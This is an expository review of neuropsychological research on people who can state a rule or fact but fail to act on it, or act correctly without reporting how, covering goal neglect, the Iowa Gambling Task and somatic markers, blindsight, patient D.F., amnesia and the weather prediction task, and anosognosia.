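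Selecting people with very low scores partly explains this pattern, because they must have been wrong on most later trials. The early trials are more informative. If these people had lost a rule while listening to the instructions, the error would probably have dominated from the first trial, but their early responses were inconsistent. Some of the correct ones may have been guesses, so the data don't show that everyone started out using the right rule.

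After these results, the task-model account put more weight on how the rules are grouped than on how many there are, and it placed the critical failure at the point when people start using the rules rather than when they hear them. At each decision, a person has to focus on the few rules that apply and set the rest aside, in a period that Bhandari and Duncan call an attentional episode. Rules from another sub-task are easy to set aside, but rules from the same sub-task interfere. Bhandari and Duncan suggest that people with high fluid intelligence can either handle larger groups of rules or divide them up better.

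There is good evidence that grouping matters. The attentional episode is more speculative, because nobody measured it directly, and a simpler possibility is that people fail to retrieve the right rule when several related ones compete. Bhandari and Duncan prefer the broader attentional explanation because people sometimes neglect rules that are very easy to retrieve, such as what an arrow pointing left means.

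"Neglect" is also a misleading word for some of these failures, because many participants seem to have been trying to follow a rule, but the wrong one. In the first experiment, there were 30 cases in which a participant got no more than half of a sub-task's critical trials right. In 11 of these, the most common error was neglect, meaning that the participant treated critical trials as ordinary ones. In eight, the participant mostly used a response from the other sub-task or an earlier task. Neglect was rarer in the second experiment, where it accounted for six of 48 cases, and the most common error was to mix up the symbols that marked ordinary and critical trials.

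### Old rules that come back

Patients can make a similar mistake by reverting to an earlier rule. Roca, García and colleagues (2017), in *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour*, describe a 70-year-old man with frontotemporal dementia, a progressive disease of the frontal and temporal lobes. He spent a minute listing words that began with "p". The examiner then asked for animals with any initial letter. He named four animals, then a fifth that happened to begin with "p", and for the rest of his time he listed "p" words that were not animals.

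Roca and colleagues found four such people among 52 whose records they reviewed. One was a healthy 70-year-old lawyer, so the error is not a reliable sign of brain disease. They then tested 101 healthy people on a series of short memory tasks with changing rules. Some items had the same answer under the current rule and the previous one, such as 2-8-8-2, which is the same forwards and backwards. People made more errors just after such an item, but they did not necessarily go back to the old rule, so the overlap seems to have disturbed performance more generally.

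The case descriptions do not mention anyone asking these people for the current rule when they made a mistake. The man who returned to "p" words may have forgotten that he was supposed to name animals, so his error resembles goal neglect but does not meet the requirement that he recall the rule.

Nieuwenhuis and colleagues used the term "goal neglect" more loosely in work on eye movements. Participants had to look away from a sudden flash, which is difficult because people tend to look at it. The results suggested that older adults and patients in a first episode of schizophrenia were unusually prone to goal neglect, while patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder were not. Each group's performance depended strongly on how much the version of the task drew attention to what was required. Looking the wrong way for a moment is a much smaller failure than ignoring a rule for twelve trials,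 and Bhandari and Duncan say it is unclear how closely the errors that researchers call goal neglect are related.

### Was the rule available during the task?

A person who states the rule correctly after the task has not lost it for good, but may still not have thought of it when the plus sign appeared. The question itself may have brought the rule back to mind. "What do you do when you see a plus?" names the signal and implies that it calls for a response, which may be what the person had been overlooking. Bhandari and Duncan acknowledge this problem, suggesting that a recall test may resemble the original instruction more closely than the task does, and so provide better reminders.

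The best reply comes from the precautions in the letter task. The slips of paper lay on the table throughout, so people hardly needed to remember which sign went with which side. Some also started obeying the sign after only repeating the rule, so it cannot have been very hard for them to retrieve. But this shows only that they could retrieve it with a little help, and eight of the 15 adults who had ignored the sign did not improve even then.

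Asking people for the rule at the moment of the error would be a more direct test, but the question might change what they do next. This risk is real, because some people did improve after repeating the rule. It also applies when a language model is asked to restate its rules partway through a task.

Recall after the task can also make knowledge look worse than it was. In two experiments, Bhandari and Duncan found 125 cases in which someone responded correctly on no more than half of the ordinary or critical trials in a sub-task. In 53 of these cases, the person afterwards reported an incorrect rule that could explain the errors, although everyone had recited all the rules correctly before starting. Some may have forgotten a rule and then responded wrongly, while others may have responded wrongly on so many trials that they came to remember the error as the rule. Bhandari and Duncan excluded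 all cases of incorrect recall when they compared simple and complex sub-tasks, so forgetting is unlikely to explain why extra rules lowered accuracy.

In the other 72 cases, as in the letter task, people broke a rule that they could state when asked. This qualifies as a knowledge-action dissociation, but it does not show whether the rule was in mind and failed to control the response or did not come to mind in time. Teuber's card-sorting patients more clearly had the rule in mind, because they said that a card was wrong as they put it down.

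## Sound knowledge and poor choices: errands and the gambling task

Some people with frontal damage do well on almost every test in the clinic but cannot manage their own affairs. They score normally on intelligence and memory tests, and some sort cards without difficulty. At home or at work, they leave things half done or make ruinous decisions. *Advances in understanding ventromedial prefrontal function* (Fellows, 2007) describes a long-standing gap, for one group of these patients, between clinicians' vivid descriptions of the problem and researchers' ability to measure it.

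One likely reason is that an examiner does much of the patient's organizing for him. She sets one problem at a time, tells him when to begin and when to stop, and redirects him if his attention drifts. Even the letter-monitoring task flashed a sign when the rule applied. Someone running errands gets no such help. To measure the failure, researchers had to build tests that left some of this organizing to the patient but could still be scored.

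### Six small tasks and a shopping street

*Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991), by Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess, describes three people whose head injuries involved the prefrontal cortex. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence. Two of them also did well on various tests meant to detect frontal damage.

Shallice and Burgess gave them two new tests. In the Six Element Test, a person must work on all of six simple tasks within a fixed time. The tasks have no natural stopping point, so the person has to decide when to move on.

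The Multiple Errands Test took place in Lamb's Conduit Street, a shopping street near the National Hospital in London. The person had to buy items such as a brown loaf and a packet of fruit pastilles, and find out what he needed to know to send a postcard. He also had to follow rules, such as spending as little money as possible.

None of this is difficult, and the tests lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, but all three patients had severe trouble with both. They typically spent too long on individual tasks, which left less time for the rest.

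On the errands, Shallice and Burgess counted broken rules separately from errands left undone, errands misunderstood and inefficiency. A patient who misunderstands an errand has a knowledge problem, and one who walks back to the same shop three times may have broken no rule. Of these errors, only a broken rule can count as a knowledge-action dissociation, and only if the patient could still state the rule.

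Shallice and Burgess concluded that neither poor memory nor poor motivation could explain the patients' difficulty. Forgetting is therefore unlikely to be the general explanation, though a person with a good memory can still forget one rule on a busy street.

The patients' good intelligence scores don't refute Duncan's account of neglect, though they seem to count against it. Shallice and Burgess used the Wechsler scales, which include tests of accumulated knowledge such as vocabulary, and the London patients might have done worse on the unfamiliar problems that Duncan's group used. Their results do show that a good score on a standard intelligence test doesn't guarantee that someone can organize half an hour of errands. They can't show how often patients combine a good score with this difficulty, because they come from only three people, all of whom had both.

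### Remembering what to do and remembering to do it

Prospective memory is memory for things one intends to do later. It requires a person to remember what she meant to do and to think of it at the right moment, and either can fail without the other. Someone who forgets to post a letter has usually just failed to think of it in time, since she can say what she meant to do as soon as a friend asks.

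An ordinary memory test measures only the first part, because the examiner's question prompts the patient to recall. A patient can therefore score well on such tests and still fail to carry out intentions. Similarly, in the delayed-instruction tests that researchers now give to language models, a model's ability to repeat an instruction when asked shows only that the content is available.

Shallice and Burgess proposed that their patients formed intentions, such as giving each task a share of the time, but could not reactivate them after a delay unless something in the situation directly signalled them. The Six Element Test provided no such signal. This could also explain why patients broke some rules, such as the instruction to economize, since nothing at a shop counter would remind them of it.

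It would not cover the woman in Moscow or the people who ignored the sign in the letter-monitoring task, because all of them had a signal to respond to. The errand tests therefore seem to involve a different kind of failure, in which nothing cues the right action and the person has to produce their own cue.

A patient might also stay too long on one task because he misjudges how much time has passed, or because he thinks of switching but cannot stop, which would be closer to perseveration. An examiner could separate these possibilities by sounding a tone every few minutes without saying what it means. If the patient then moves on, he had retained the intention and only needed something to remind him of it. A patient who says he ought to move on but continues with the same task has trouble acting on the intention.

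### EVR: sensible answers and a disordered life

The neurologist Antonio Damasio's best-known patient, known by the initials EVR, had trouble with much larger decisions. In *Impaired social response reversal*, Blair and Cipolotti (2000) call him probably the best-documented case of emotional and behavioural change after damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets. This area overlaps with the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower and inner part of the frontal lobes, and most work on patients like EVR uses the second term.

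EVR had been successful at work and settled at home until he developed a frontal tumour, which surgeons removed. Afterwards his intelligence remained well above average, but he could not keep a job, went bankrupt in a business venture and divorced twice.

In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested whether he still knew how people ought to behave and what would follow if they behaved otherwise. They asked him to think of ways to handle awkward social situations, predict the consequences of actions and reason about moral dilemmas. He did at least as well as healthy people. Saver and Damasio concluded that he could still access and use his social knowledge, and that what they called his "acquired sociopathy" had some other cause.

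Answering questions about a situation in the interview was much easier for EVR than acting in one. Someone else described the situation, he had time to think, and he did not have to choose one option and face the consequences. At work he would have had to notice for himself that a situation called for judgement. His answers show that he had the knowledge when asked for it in that form. Whether they show more depends on how closely the question matched the action, a general problem discussed in a later section.

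Other patients with similar damage seem to lack some social knowledge. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005) compared how well 20 patients with ventromedial damage, nine patients with damage to the upper outer part of the frontal lobes and 23 healthy people read other people's nonverbal expressions of emotion. Only the ventromedial group did worse than the healthy people. This is consistent with the findings on EVR, because noticing that a colleague is angry is different from knowing what to do about it. But EVR's good answers alone cannot establish that social knowledge is intact in other patients who behave badly after ventromedial damage.

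### The Iowa Gambling Task

EVR's history of divorce and bankruptcy is compelling, but it is a poor experiment because nobody can say how a healthy man would have fared in the same marriages and business. Damasio's group at the University of Iowa wanted a task that had the uncertainty, rewards and penalties of decisions about marriage and business, but that gave everyone the same choices. The result was a card game, which Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) describe in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*.

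The player is given four decks of cards, A to D, and a loan of $2,000 in play money, and tries to win as much as possible. He turns over one card at a time from any deck. Every card pays something, and some cards also carry a penalty, which the player cannot predict. The game ends after 100 cards, though the player doesn't know this.

| | Decks A and B | Decks C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on every card | $100 | $50 |
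| Total penalties over ten cards | $1,250 | $250 |
| Net result over ten cards | −$250 | +$250 |
| Average result per card | −$25 | +$25 |

Within each pair, one deck has frequent smaller penalties and the other has rare large ones. Players see only the cards they turn, so they must learn from experience that the decks with the bigger gains lose money overall. Healthy people usually try all four decks and gradually move towards C and D. Patients with ventromedial damage tend to keep choosing from A and B.

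A low score alone leaves it open whether a patient has learned which decks are bad. To find out, the researchers had to ask.

### Players who knew the bad decks and still chose them

*Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), by Bechara and three colleagues, reports an experiment with ten healthy people and six patients with ventromedial damage. The experimenters interrupted the game after 20 cards and every ten cards after that. Each time they said, "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game," and asked how the player felt about it.

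They used the answers to divide the game into periods. In the "pre-hunch" period, which began at about the tenth card for healthy players, people had met some penalties but said they had no idea what was going on. In the "hunch" period, from about card 50, they liked or disliked certain decks and guessed which were risky. In the "conceptual" period, from about card 80, they could say with confidence which decks were bad and why. Three of the ten healthy players never reached the conceptual period but still chose mostly from the good decks.

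The experimenters also measured skin conductance, which rises when emotional arousal makes people sweat. Both the patients and the healthy players showed this response after winning or losing. Healthy players also began to show it in the five seconds before they picked a card, more strongly when they were considering a bad deck. According to the 1997 paper, both these early responses and a preference for the good decks appeared before the players could say which decks were good.

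None of the patients developed the warning responses. Three of them still reached the conceptual period and correctly described which decks were bad, but kept choosing badly.

The two halves of this result do not amount to a double dissociation, because the healthy people were not impaired in anything. They adopted the strategy before they reported it, which may only mean that the questions picked up their knowledge late. The finding that patients stated the strategy but did not act on it does not have this weakness, because broad questions that miss knowledge can only make a patient seem to know less than he does.

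The patient findings are also limited because they come from only three people. Unlike the single tap in Moscow, the wrong choice had an obvious attraction, because decks A and B paid twice as much on every card. A patient who knows that deck A loses money overall but still takes $100 now could be showing ordinary weakness of will, or something like it.

### Damasio's explanation: a missing emotional signal

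The somatic marker hypothesis is Damasio's account of what these patients lack. "Somatic" means bodily, and a somatic marker is an emotional reaction that experience has attached to the expected outcome of a choice. In the card game it would work roughly as follows:

1. A player picks from deck B and loses $1,250. The loss upsets him, with changes in his body such as sweating.
2. His brain links this reaction with choosing from deck B. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is essential for using the link.
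3. When he next considers deck B, some of the reaction returns, either in the body itself or as a pattern in the brain that imitates the bodily change.
4. The reaction acts as an alarm that turns him away. Good outcomes produce an attraction instead.

The player may experience the third step as a gut feeling or may not notice it. Damage to the ventromedial cortex would leave the first step intact and break the third. The patient still reacts when he loses money, and he can remember the loss and explain that the deck is bad, but considering the deck again doesn't alarm him. The skin-conductance results fit this account well, since the patients responded after picking a card but not before.

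In Damasio's account, as in Luria's, the person can report what he knows, but that knowledge has too little effect on what he does. Damasio says more specifically that an emotional signal is missing, and researchers can try to measure that signal.

Bechara and colleagues note that patients who lack normal emotional reactions decide better than healthy people in certain tasks, so emotion does not always improve decisions.

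A second experiment makes the skin responses harder to interpret. Decks A and B lost money overall, but their results also varied more from card to card, so a response before choosing from them could reflect either a learned warning or suspense. A group led by Tomb changed the payoffs so that the good decks varied more. People then showed stronger skin responses before choosing from the good decks, which they clearly preferred. Damasio's group answered that the responses in this version may have reflected a positive marker. That is possible, but skin conductance measures only how aroused someone is, and the player would need some further signal to tell a warning from an attraction. Nobody had produced evidence of such a signal when the dispute over the gambling task began in 2004.

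### Asking better questions

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that healthy players had known more than they said. When asked broadly to tell all they know, people may not recall every relevant detail, and they may keep tentative ideas to themselves. So Maia and McClelland randomly assigned 40 Carnegie Mellon University students to two groups of 20. One group answered the original questions, and the other answered a structured questionnaire at the same points in the game.

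The questionnaire asked players to rate each deck and to say which they would choose if they had to stay with one deck for the rest of the game. It also asked how much each deck paid, how often it carried a penalty and how large the penalties were. From these answers, Maia and McClelland could calculate the average return a player should expect from each deck, even if the player had not worked it out. For example, if a player said that a deck paid $100 a card and carried a $1,250 penalty on one card in ten, the expected average was 100 − (1/10 × 1,250), or −$25 per card.

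Maia and McClelland also changed what counted as a good choice, scoring each choice against the two decks that had done best for that player so far. The cards in each deck come in the same fixed order for every player, and the $100 decks do better early in the game. Someone who prefers deck B after several wins in a row is therefore choosing sensibly on the evidence he has.

From the first set of questions, asked after 20 cards, most players showed on every measure that they could identify a good deck. Their answers tended to reflect this knowledge more consistently than their choices did. When players chose well, they could nearly always give figures that would have justified the choice. One exception was a player who seemed to give up after his second loss of $1,250 and picked almost equally from all four decks, so some of his choices were good by luck. Another player gave figures that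 did not support her choices at three points in the game, but her explanations in words did.

Independent raters judged the answers of the students who were asked the original, broad questions. On the classification closest to the 1997 method, 60 per cent of these students never reached the conceptual period, against 30 per cent in the original experiment, so they were not an unusually knowledgeable group. Students from the same population nevertheless looked well informed when the experimenters asked specific questions.

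The detailed questions seem to have taught the players little. Those who answered the questionnaire took an average of 63.6 cards from decks C and D, and the others took 58.6, which is not a significant difference. As in the letter-monitoring task, though, asking people what they knew changed what they did. More of them chose a good deck on the card straight after the questionnaire, apparently because some acted on their own answer about which deck they would stay with. The effect faded after that one card.

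This is strong evidence against the claim that healthy people decide well in this game before they know what to do. The original support was also weaker than the 1997 paper's title implies, because the early preference for the good decks was not statistically significant. Bechara and colleagues reply that the warning responses began when players had at most a hunch. That is hard to reconcile with how much the students could report after 20 cards. But nobody questioned them earlier, so an emotional response in the first few turns remains possible. Maia and McClelland also acknowledge that a player who can report a good reason for a choice may not have chosen for that reason.

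Their experiment included no patients, so it does not directly address people who know which decks are bad and choose them anyway. The finer questions would probably have uncovered more knowledge in patients too, and widened the gap between their answers and their choices. But the healthy students also knew more than they acted on, perhaps because some were exploring or enjoying a risk. A patient's gap is therefore evidence of an effect of brain damage only if it is larger than the gap in healthy players.

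### Changing the order of the cards

The fixed order of the cards also matters for the patients. The first penalty in one of the $100 decks is a loss of $1,250, and according to Maia and McClelland it comes only after nine cards that pay out with no penalty. By then a player has good reason to like the deck. To do well, the player must then learn that it loses money overall and change his choices. Psychologists call this reversal learning, and a person who finds it difficult will perseverate, or keep choosing the same deck.

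In *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, Fellows and Farah (2005) tested whether this difficulty could explain the patients' poor play. They kept the decks and payoffs but changed the order of the cards so that the $100 decks no longer looked attractive at the start. Patients with ventromedial damage did worse than healthy people with the original order, but their overall performance was indistinguishable from that of healthy people with the new order.

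This finding is a serious problem for the broad version of the somatic marker account. If patients choose badly because bad decks do not alarm them, they should do so whatever order the cards come in. The finding also counts against an earlier suggestion by Damasio's group that the patients are insensitive to the future. As Maia and McClelland point out, the penalty in this game comes with the card that causes it, so even someone who cares only about the next card has reason to avoid decks A and B. The comparison that found no difference could have missed a modest one, especially with the small groups usual in lesion research, but the contrast between the two versions is hard to dismiss.

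Simpler experiments give similar results. In one that Rolls and colleagues published in 1994, two patterns appeared one at a time on a touch screen. Patients won a point for touching one pattern and lost a point for touching the other. Once they had learned this, the experimenters reversed the rule. Patients with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes could report that the rule had changed but kept responding as before.

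This result is in some ways clearer evidence about knowledge and action than the gambling task result. The patients had no odds to estimate, and neither pattern offered a larger immediate gain after the swap. Damasio's group objected that the patients' damage extended beyond the ventromedial area. Fellows and Farah answered this objection in 2003 by studying patients with damage confined to that area. These patients learned the first rule normally but had trouble when it reversed.

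Bechara and colleagues reply that many ventromedial patients excel at the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. This is good evidence against a general inability to change, though in card sorting the old rule soon stops working, whereas decks A and B continue to pay between penalties. They add that patients in the gambling task do leave a bad deck after a loss, as healthy people do, but return to it sooner and more often. Stout's mathematical analysis of the patients' choices suggested that they relied more on the most recent result than on the whole run of past results.

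Their most general reply is that reversal itself requires an emotional signal to stop the old response, and that this signal is a somatic marker. That would reconcile the two accounts, but it would also make the hypothesis much narrower. If patients choose normally whenever they have no earlier preference to overcome, then emotional signals are needed to stop a previously rewarded response, rather than to guide decisions in general.

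A poor score on the gambling task does not by itself identify a patient's problem. Fellows and Farah found that patients with damage to the upper outer part of the frontal lobes also did badly, and that difficulty with reversal did not seem to explain their poor scores. Bechara and colleagues agree, and suggest that these patients have trouble with working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it.

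The reversal account describes when the ventromedial patients fail, but it doesn't explain why they still choose badly when they can report that the rule has changed, which is all they need to know. Maia and McClelland call this a fascinating question that nobody has fully answered. They suggest that the damage could disconnect conscious knowledge from both behaviour and the skin's response. The missing warning responses would then be a second effect of the same damage and would not explain the bad choices.

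## Acting correctly without being able to say how

Most of the patients described so far could say more than they could do, but some people do a task well and answer questions about it badly. They are important evidence, even though many of them have damage far from the frontal lobes, because they show that the difficulty of acting can't explain every case. Acting takes timing, attention and the suppression of other responses, while answering a question takes only a few words, so almost any brain damage might impair action first. That could explain the earlier patients, but it would not produce the opposite pattern.

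Maia and McClelland asked healthy players of the gambling task better questions and found that they knew which decks were good. The task had previously seemed to show people choosing correctly without being able to say how. Such claims depend heavily on what the examiner asks, and the questions differ a good deal across the four best-known demonstrations.

### H.M. and the mirror

Surgeons treated H.M.'s severe epilepsy by removing tissue from both of his temporal lobes, including the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories of events. Afterwards he forgot events soon after they happened. Brenda Milner asked him to trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. *Unwrapping the mirror tracing task* explains that the star has a double outline and the person must keep the pencil between the lines. The examiner records how long the tracing takes and how often the pencil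 crosses a line. Beginners find changes of direction especially hard because their practised movements conflict with what they see in the mirror.

H.M. improved at a drawing task over three days, although each day he had no memory of it and it did not even feel familiar. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* accepts this result but denies that it shows skill without knowledge. The examiner told H.M. what to do each time, and he could use those instructions while he drew. Forgetting this later doesn't mean he lacked the knowledge at the time.

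The objection is a good one, because H.M. could not say that he had practised, but his drawing depended on different knowledge, how to steer the pencil, which healthy people can't fully describe either.

How H.M. improved at mirror drawing is less clear than it once seemed. When people see their movements displaced, they partly correct for it automatically. According to *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, this automatic correction works against them in mirror tasks, even after a few days of practice. H.M. may have worked out a deliberate strategy from scratch each day, but that alone would not explain why he improved from one day to the next.

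### Guessing about things unseen

Blindsight, in which people guess correctly about things they report not seeing, allows a closer comparison of what a person reports with what she does. *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing* credits Pöppel, Held and Frost with the first demonstration. Their patients, who had damage to the occipital lobe at the back of the brain, located stimuli in the blind part of their field of view by guessing.

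The method is called forced choice because the patient has to answer even if she thinks she is only guessing. If the options are O and X, random guessing is right half the time, so an examiner can tell whether she does better than chance. Lawrence Weiskrantz, whose group named the phenomenon, added what he called "commentary keys". *A little history goes a long way* describes how the patient pressed a key after every guess to indicate whether she had seen the stimulus. This gave the examiner measures of both knowledge and action on the same trial, which the card-sorting studies lacked.

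Patients with blindsight can tell an O from an X and distinguish lines at different angles. *Unconscious knowledge* adds that some may grasp objects in the blind area or walk around obstacles without being made to guess. The survey also separates type I patients, who report no awareness at all, from type II patients, who sense something that does not seem visual.

One explanation for blindsight is that a little visual cortex survives the injury, enough to support a guess but not enough for awareness. *Have I Been Touched?* rejects this idea because blindsight also occurs in people who have lost all of the relevant cortex through hemispherectomy, the surgical removal of a brain hemisphere.

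### Posting a card through a slot

The patient D.F. survived carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988 but could no longer recognize objects by their shape. *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* describes how David Milner and his colleagues tested her with a large slot that they set at different angles in an upright disc. Her attempts to describe or otherwise indicate the angle bore little or no relation to the true one. But when they asked her to put her hand or a card through the slot, she had no difficulty. On video, her hand began turning the right way as soon as it left the starting position, so she cannot have relied on feeling the edge of the slot.

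*A neurological dissociation between perceiving objects and grasping them* (Goodale, Milner and colleagues, 1991) reports the same result with a better-matched test. D.F. could not turn a flat plaque in her hand to match a slot while her arm was still, but she could post it through the slot accurately. Both tasks used the same hand and object and required the same information about the slot, so an inability to find words for angles cannot explain her failure. She also moved her hand and fingers accurately towards solid objects, although she could not perceive their size, shape or orientation properly.

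*The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014) traces an influential theory partly to patient D.F. The theory holds that a lower, or ventral, pathway through the brain supports what we consciously see, while an upper, or dorsal, pathway guides movement. People with optic ataxia, usually after damage to the dorsal pathway, can describe what they see but have severe trouble acting on it. In one comparison, a woman with optic ataxia could easily tell irregularly shaped objects apart but placed her fingers badly when she picked them up, whereas D.F. placed her fingers well on objects she could not tell apart.

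*Pointing in Visual Periphery* notes that she also has a small area of damage in her left parietal lobe, along the dorsal pathway, and thinner than normal cortex in the same region on both sides. Because her damage does not fit neatly within the theory's division between the pathways, it is harder to say which pathway does what. That does not change the finding that she could post the plaque but could not match it.

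### Forecasting the weather from cards

The weather prediction task is the only one of the four in which people have to learn how signals relate to outcomes. *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?* describes the usual version. The player sees one, two or three of four tarot cards, which gives 14 possible combinations, and predicts rain or sunshine. One card goes with rain on 75 per cent of trials and another with sunshine on 75 per cent. The other two each favour one outcome on only 57 per cent of trials. The player usually learns after each prediction whether it was right.

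The same cards can precede either outcome, so remembering one trial doesn't help much. The player has to pick up the odds over many trials. In *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia*, Knowlton, Squire and Gluck gave three such tasks to amnesic patients and healthy people. The patients improved from 50 per cent correct to about 65 per cent, at the same rate as the healthy group.

Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996), in *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans*, compared amnesic patients with people who had Parkinson's disease without dementia. Parkinson's disease damages the neostriatum, a group of cells deep in the brain. The amnesic patients learned the weather predictions normally but remembered very little about the session. The Parkinson's patients remembered the session but failed to learn the predictions. This is a double dissociation, so a difference in difficulty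 between the two tests is unlikely to explain the results.

The finding that amnesic patients learned normally mainly concerns early learning. Shohamy et al. (2004) say that the patients matched healthy people "initially", and *Effect of emotion on hippocampal-dependent associative binding* reports no deficit over at least the first 50 trials. Healthy people may start to benefit from memorizing the cards later on.

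### Patients who deny a paralysis

H.M. and the amnesic card players had little to report, but patients with anosognosia, a lack of awareness of one's own disorder, may insist on something false. For example, a patient whose stroke has paralysed one side of the body, most often the left, may say that he can raise the paralysed arm or climb stairs. *The neurological implications of metacognition* reports anosognosia in 10 to 18 per cent of people with weakness on one side soon after a stroke. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* reports that some patients still deny the problem after failing to move, or claim to have made movements they did not make.

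An examiner can compare such a patient's words with his behaviour by asking him to do a two-handed task, such as lifting a tray of glasses. A person with two working hands would hold both ends, while someone allowing for a paralysed arm would put his good hand under the middle. If the patient says that both arms work but reaches for the middle, his behaviour fits his condition better than his answer does. The opposite mismatch occurs if he admits the paralysis but lifts one end as though his other hand would lift the other. To detect either mismatch, the examiner has to score the interview and the approach to the tray separately.

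*Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, a review, describes patients who denied their paralysis but avoided tasks that needed the paralysed limb, and others who denied it but chose a way of doing a movement task that took it into account. The review also distinguishes spoken anosognosia from a nonverbal form, in which patients' behaviour fails to take account of the paralysis. Some patients also contradicted themselves, not denying the paralysis when asked about it but claiming to have moved when asked to move. About a third of patients made such claims when asked to move one limb, and about half did when asked to move both.

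A patient who reaches for the middle of the tray may not know that he is paralysed. After a few days in hospital he may have got used to lifting things with one hand, so an unfamiliar task is a better test. Another possibility is that he knows about the paralysis but finds it too painful to admit. *Implicit Selective Attention* describes a 2007 experiment by Nardone and colleagues that avoids the problem of habit. Patients who were unaware of their paralysis responded more slowly than healthy people when distracting words were about paralysis, but not when they were neutral. The words about paralysis evidently had some significance for the patients. This does not show that they knew "my left arm does not move", since a frightened patient in a stroke ward might react to such words anyway.

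### Asking the right question sensitively enough

Shanks and St. John's *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (1994) sets out two tests for claims that people have learned something without being aware of it. The information criterion requires the examiner to ask about the information that actually drives the behaviour. The sensitivity criterion requires the question to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge, or at least to detect it as well as the task does.

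In a 1987 experiment by Lewicki and colleagues, people watched a target appear in one of four quarters of a screen and pressed the matching button. In each run of seven trials, the target's positions on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6 determined its position on trial 7. Over 4,608 runs, people got faster on the seventh trial, and they slowed down when the experimenters changed the rules. Nobody could report a rule or even say which four earlier trials mattered.

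However, people did not need the complete rule to get faster. After some positions on the sixth trial, the target was twice as likely to appear in either of two quarters as in either of the other two. Someone who had noticed this could have responded faster and explained why, but Lewicki's group gave credit only for a complete sequence, so their test fails the information criterion.

The experiment also fails the sensitivity criterion. During the task, the screen, the keyboard and the rapid pace help people retrieve what they have learned, but an interview afterwards provides none of these reminders. Shanks and St. John pointed out that people often recognize things they cannot recall unprompted. They proposed making the question and the task as similar as possible, so that only the instructions differ.

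Questioning people while they learn would avoid the problem of forgetting, but the questions can create the knowledge that the examiner wants to measure. In a study by Baeyens and colleagues, people saw pairs of pictures and later tried to identify which had gone together. They seemed to be aware of 18 per cent of the pairings if they were only tested afterwards, and 77 per cent if they had also answered questions during learning.

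The criteria are strict but not impossible to meet. Michael Stadler repeated Lewicki's experiment, then showed people the first six positions and asked them to predict the seventh. They did no better than chance. Shanks and St. John suspected that people had forgotten the patterns during this test. Stadler and Peter Frensch replied in a commentary on the article that nobody had got more than two of the first eight predictions right, and two is the number expected by chance. With 24 patterns shown only twice each, the test could have missed a little knowledge, but it is much better evidence than a failure to recite the rule.

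### Does the weather task pass?

The 1996 weather experiment fails the information criterion because its questionnaire covered the session and the look of the cards, while the predictions depended on how the cards related to the weather. A patient might believe that a certain card means rain without remembering where she learned it, just as most people know that Paris is in France without remembering being told. Shanks and St. John had already made this point about amnesia research in general. Showing the patient one card and asking how likely rain was would meet the criterion.

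The questionnaire does better on sensitivity, because if it had been too crude to detect memories, the Parkinson's patients should have done badly on it too. Shanks and St. John accepted similar reasoning about an earlier experiment, in which amnesic patients judged as well as healthy people whether new strings of letters fitted a hidden set of rules, but were very poor at recognizing the strings they had studied. They agreed that the patients had a real problem remembering events, but not that the patients had been unaware of what they were learning.

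Healthy people seem to know more about the weather task than is usually assumed. *Self-insight in probabilistic categorization* disputes the claim that even children learn it implicitly, meaning without being able to report what they have learned. In *Paired-Associate and Feedback-Based Weather Prediction Tasks Support Multiple Category Learning Systems*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2016) tried to reduce what people could report and tested whether their predictions got worse. Some people made predictions and received feedback, while others just saw the cards together with the weather. Cutting each training trial from seven seconds to three reduced reportable knowledge in both groups, but accuracy fell only in the group that had learned without feedback. This is decent evidence that people learn something besides reportable knowledge from feedback, though finding no drop in accuracy is weaker evidence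 than finding a clear one.

In their commentary, Larry Squire, Stephan Hamann and Barbara Knowlton objected to the emphasis on awareness. They argued that the distinction between kinds of memory is based on different brain systems and would hold even if nobody could determine what people were aware of. Rabbits and cats, for example, can learn to blink at a signal after researchers disconnect the forebrain from the circuits that control the blink, so conscious knowledge can hardly be necessary for this kind of learning. In another commentary, Dianne Berry asked why researchers should assume that learning is conscious until someone proves otherwise.

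Reber (2013) also notes that nobody can prove a complete absence of awareness, and considers defining declarative memory as whatever depends on a system in the inner temporal lobes. This definition is precise and useful for studying the brain, but it cannot show that a patient has a knowledge-action dissociation, because it leaves open whether she could have said which card meant rain.

*Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning* discusses the possibility that there is only one memory system, not two, and that amnesia slows it. If each experience changed memory only slightly, a person could learn the odds over many trials without remembering any one event. But the paper's results suggested that amnesic patients learn quickly. A slow rate would also not explain the Parkinson's patients, who remembered the session but did not learn the odds.

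### Does blindsight pass?

Blindsight studies meet the information criterion more easily, because the examiner can ask about the same flash or shape that the patient has just guessed about. Sensitivity is harder to establish, because a patient with a very faint impression may not count it as seeing, and may answer "no" to a yes-or-no question while using the impression to guess.

In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) found the usual signs of blindsight in a patient known as GR in two experiments. A third suggested that she had conscious but severely degraded vision. *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* reports similar results from another patient, SL. When she could answer only yes or no, she discriminated colour, contrast, motion and the direction of lines better than chance without acknowledging that she saw anything. When she used a four-level scale to rate how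 clearly she saw each stimulus, the blindsight disappeared, and she judged contrast better than chance only when she reported some experience of seeing.

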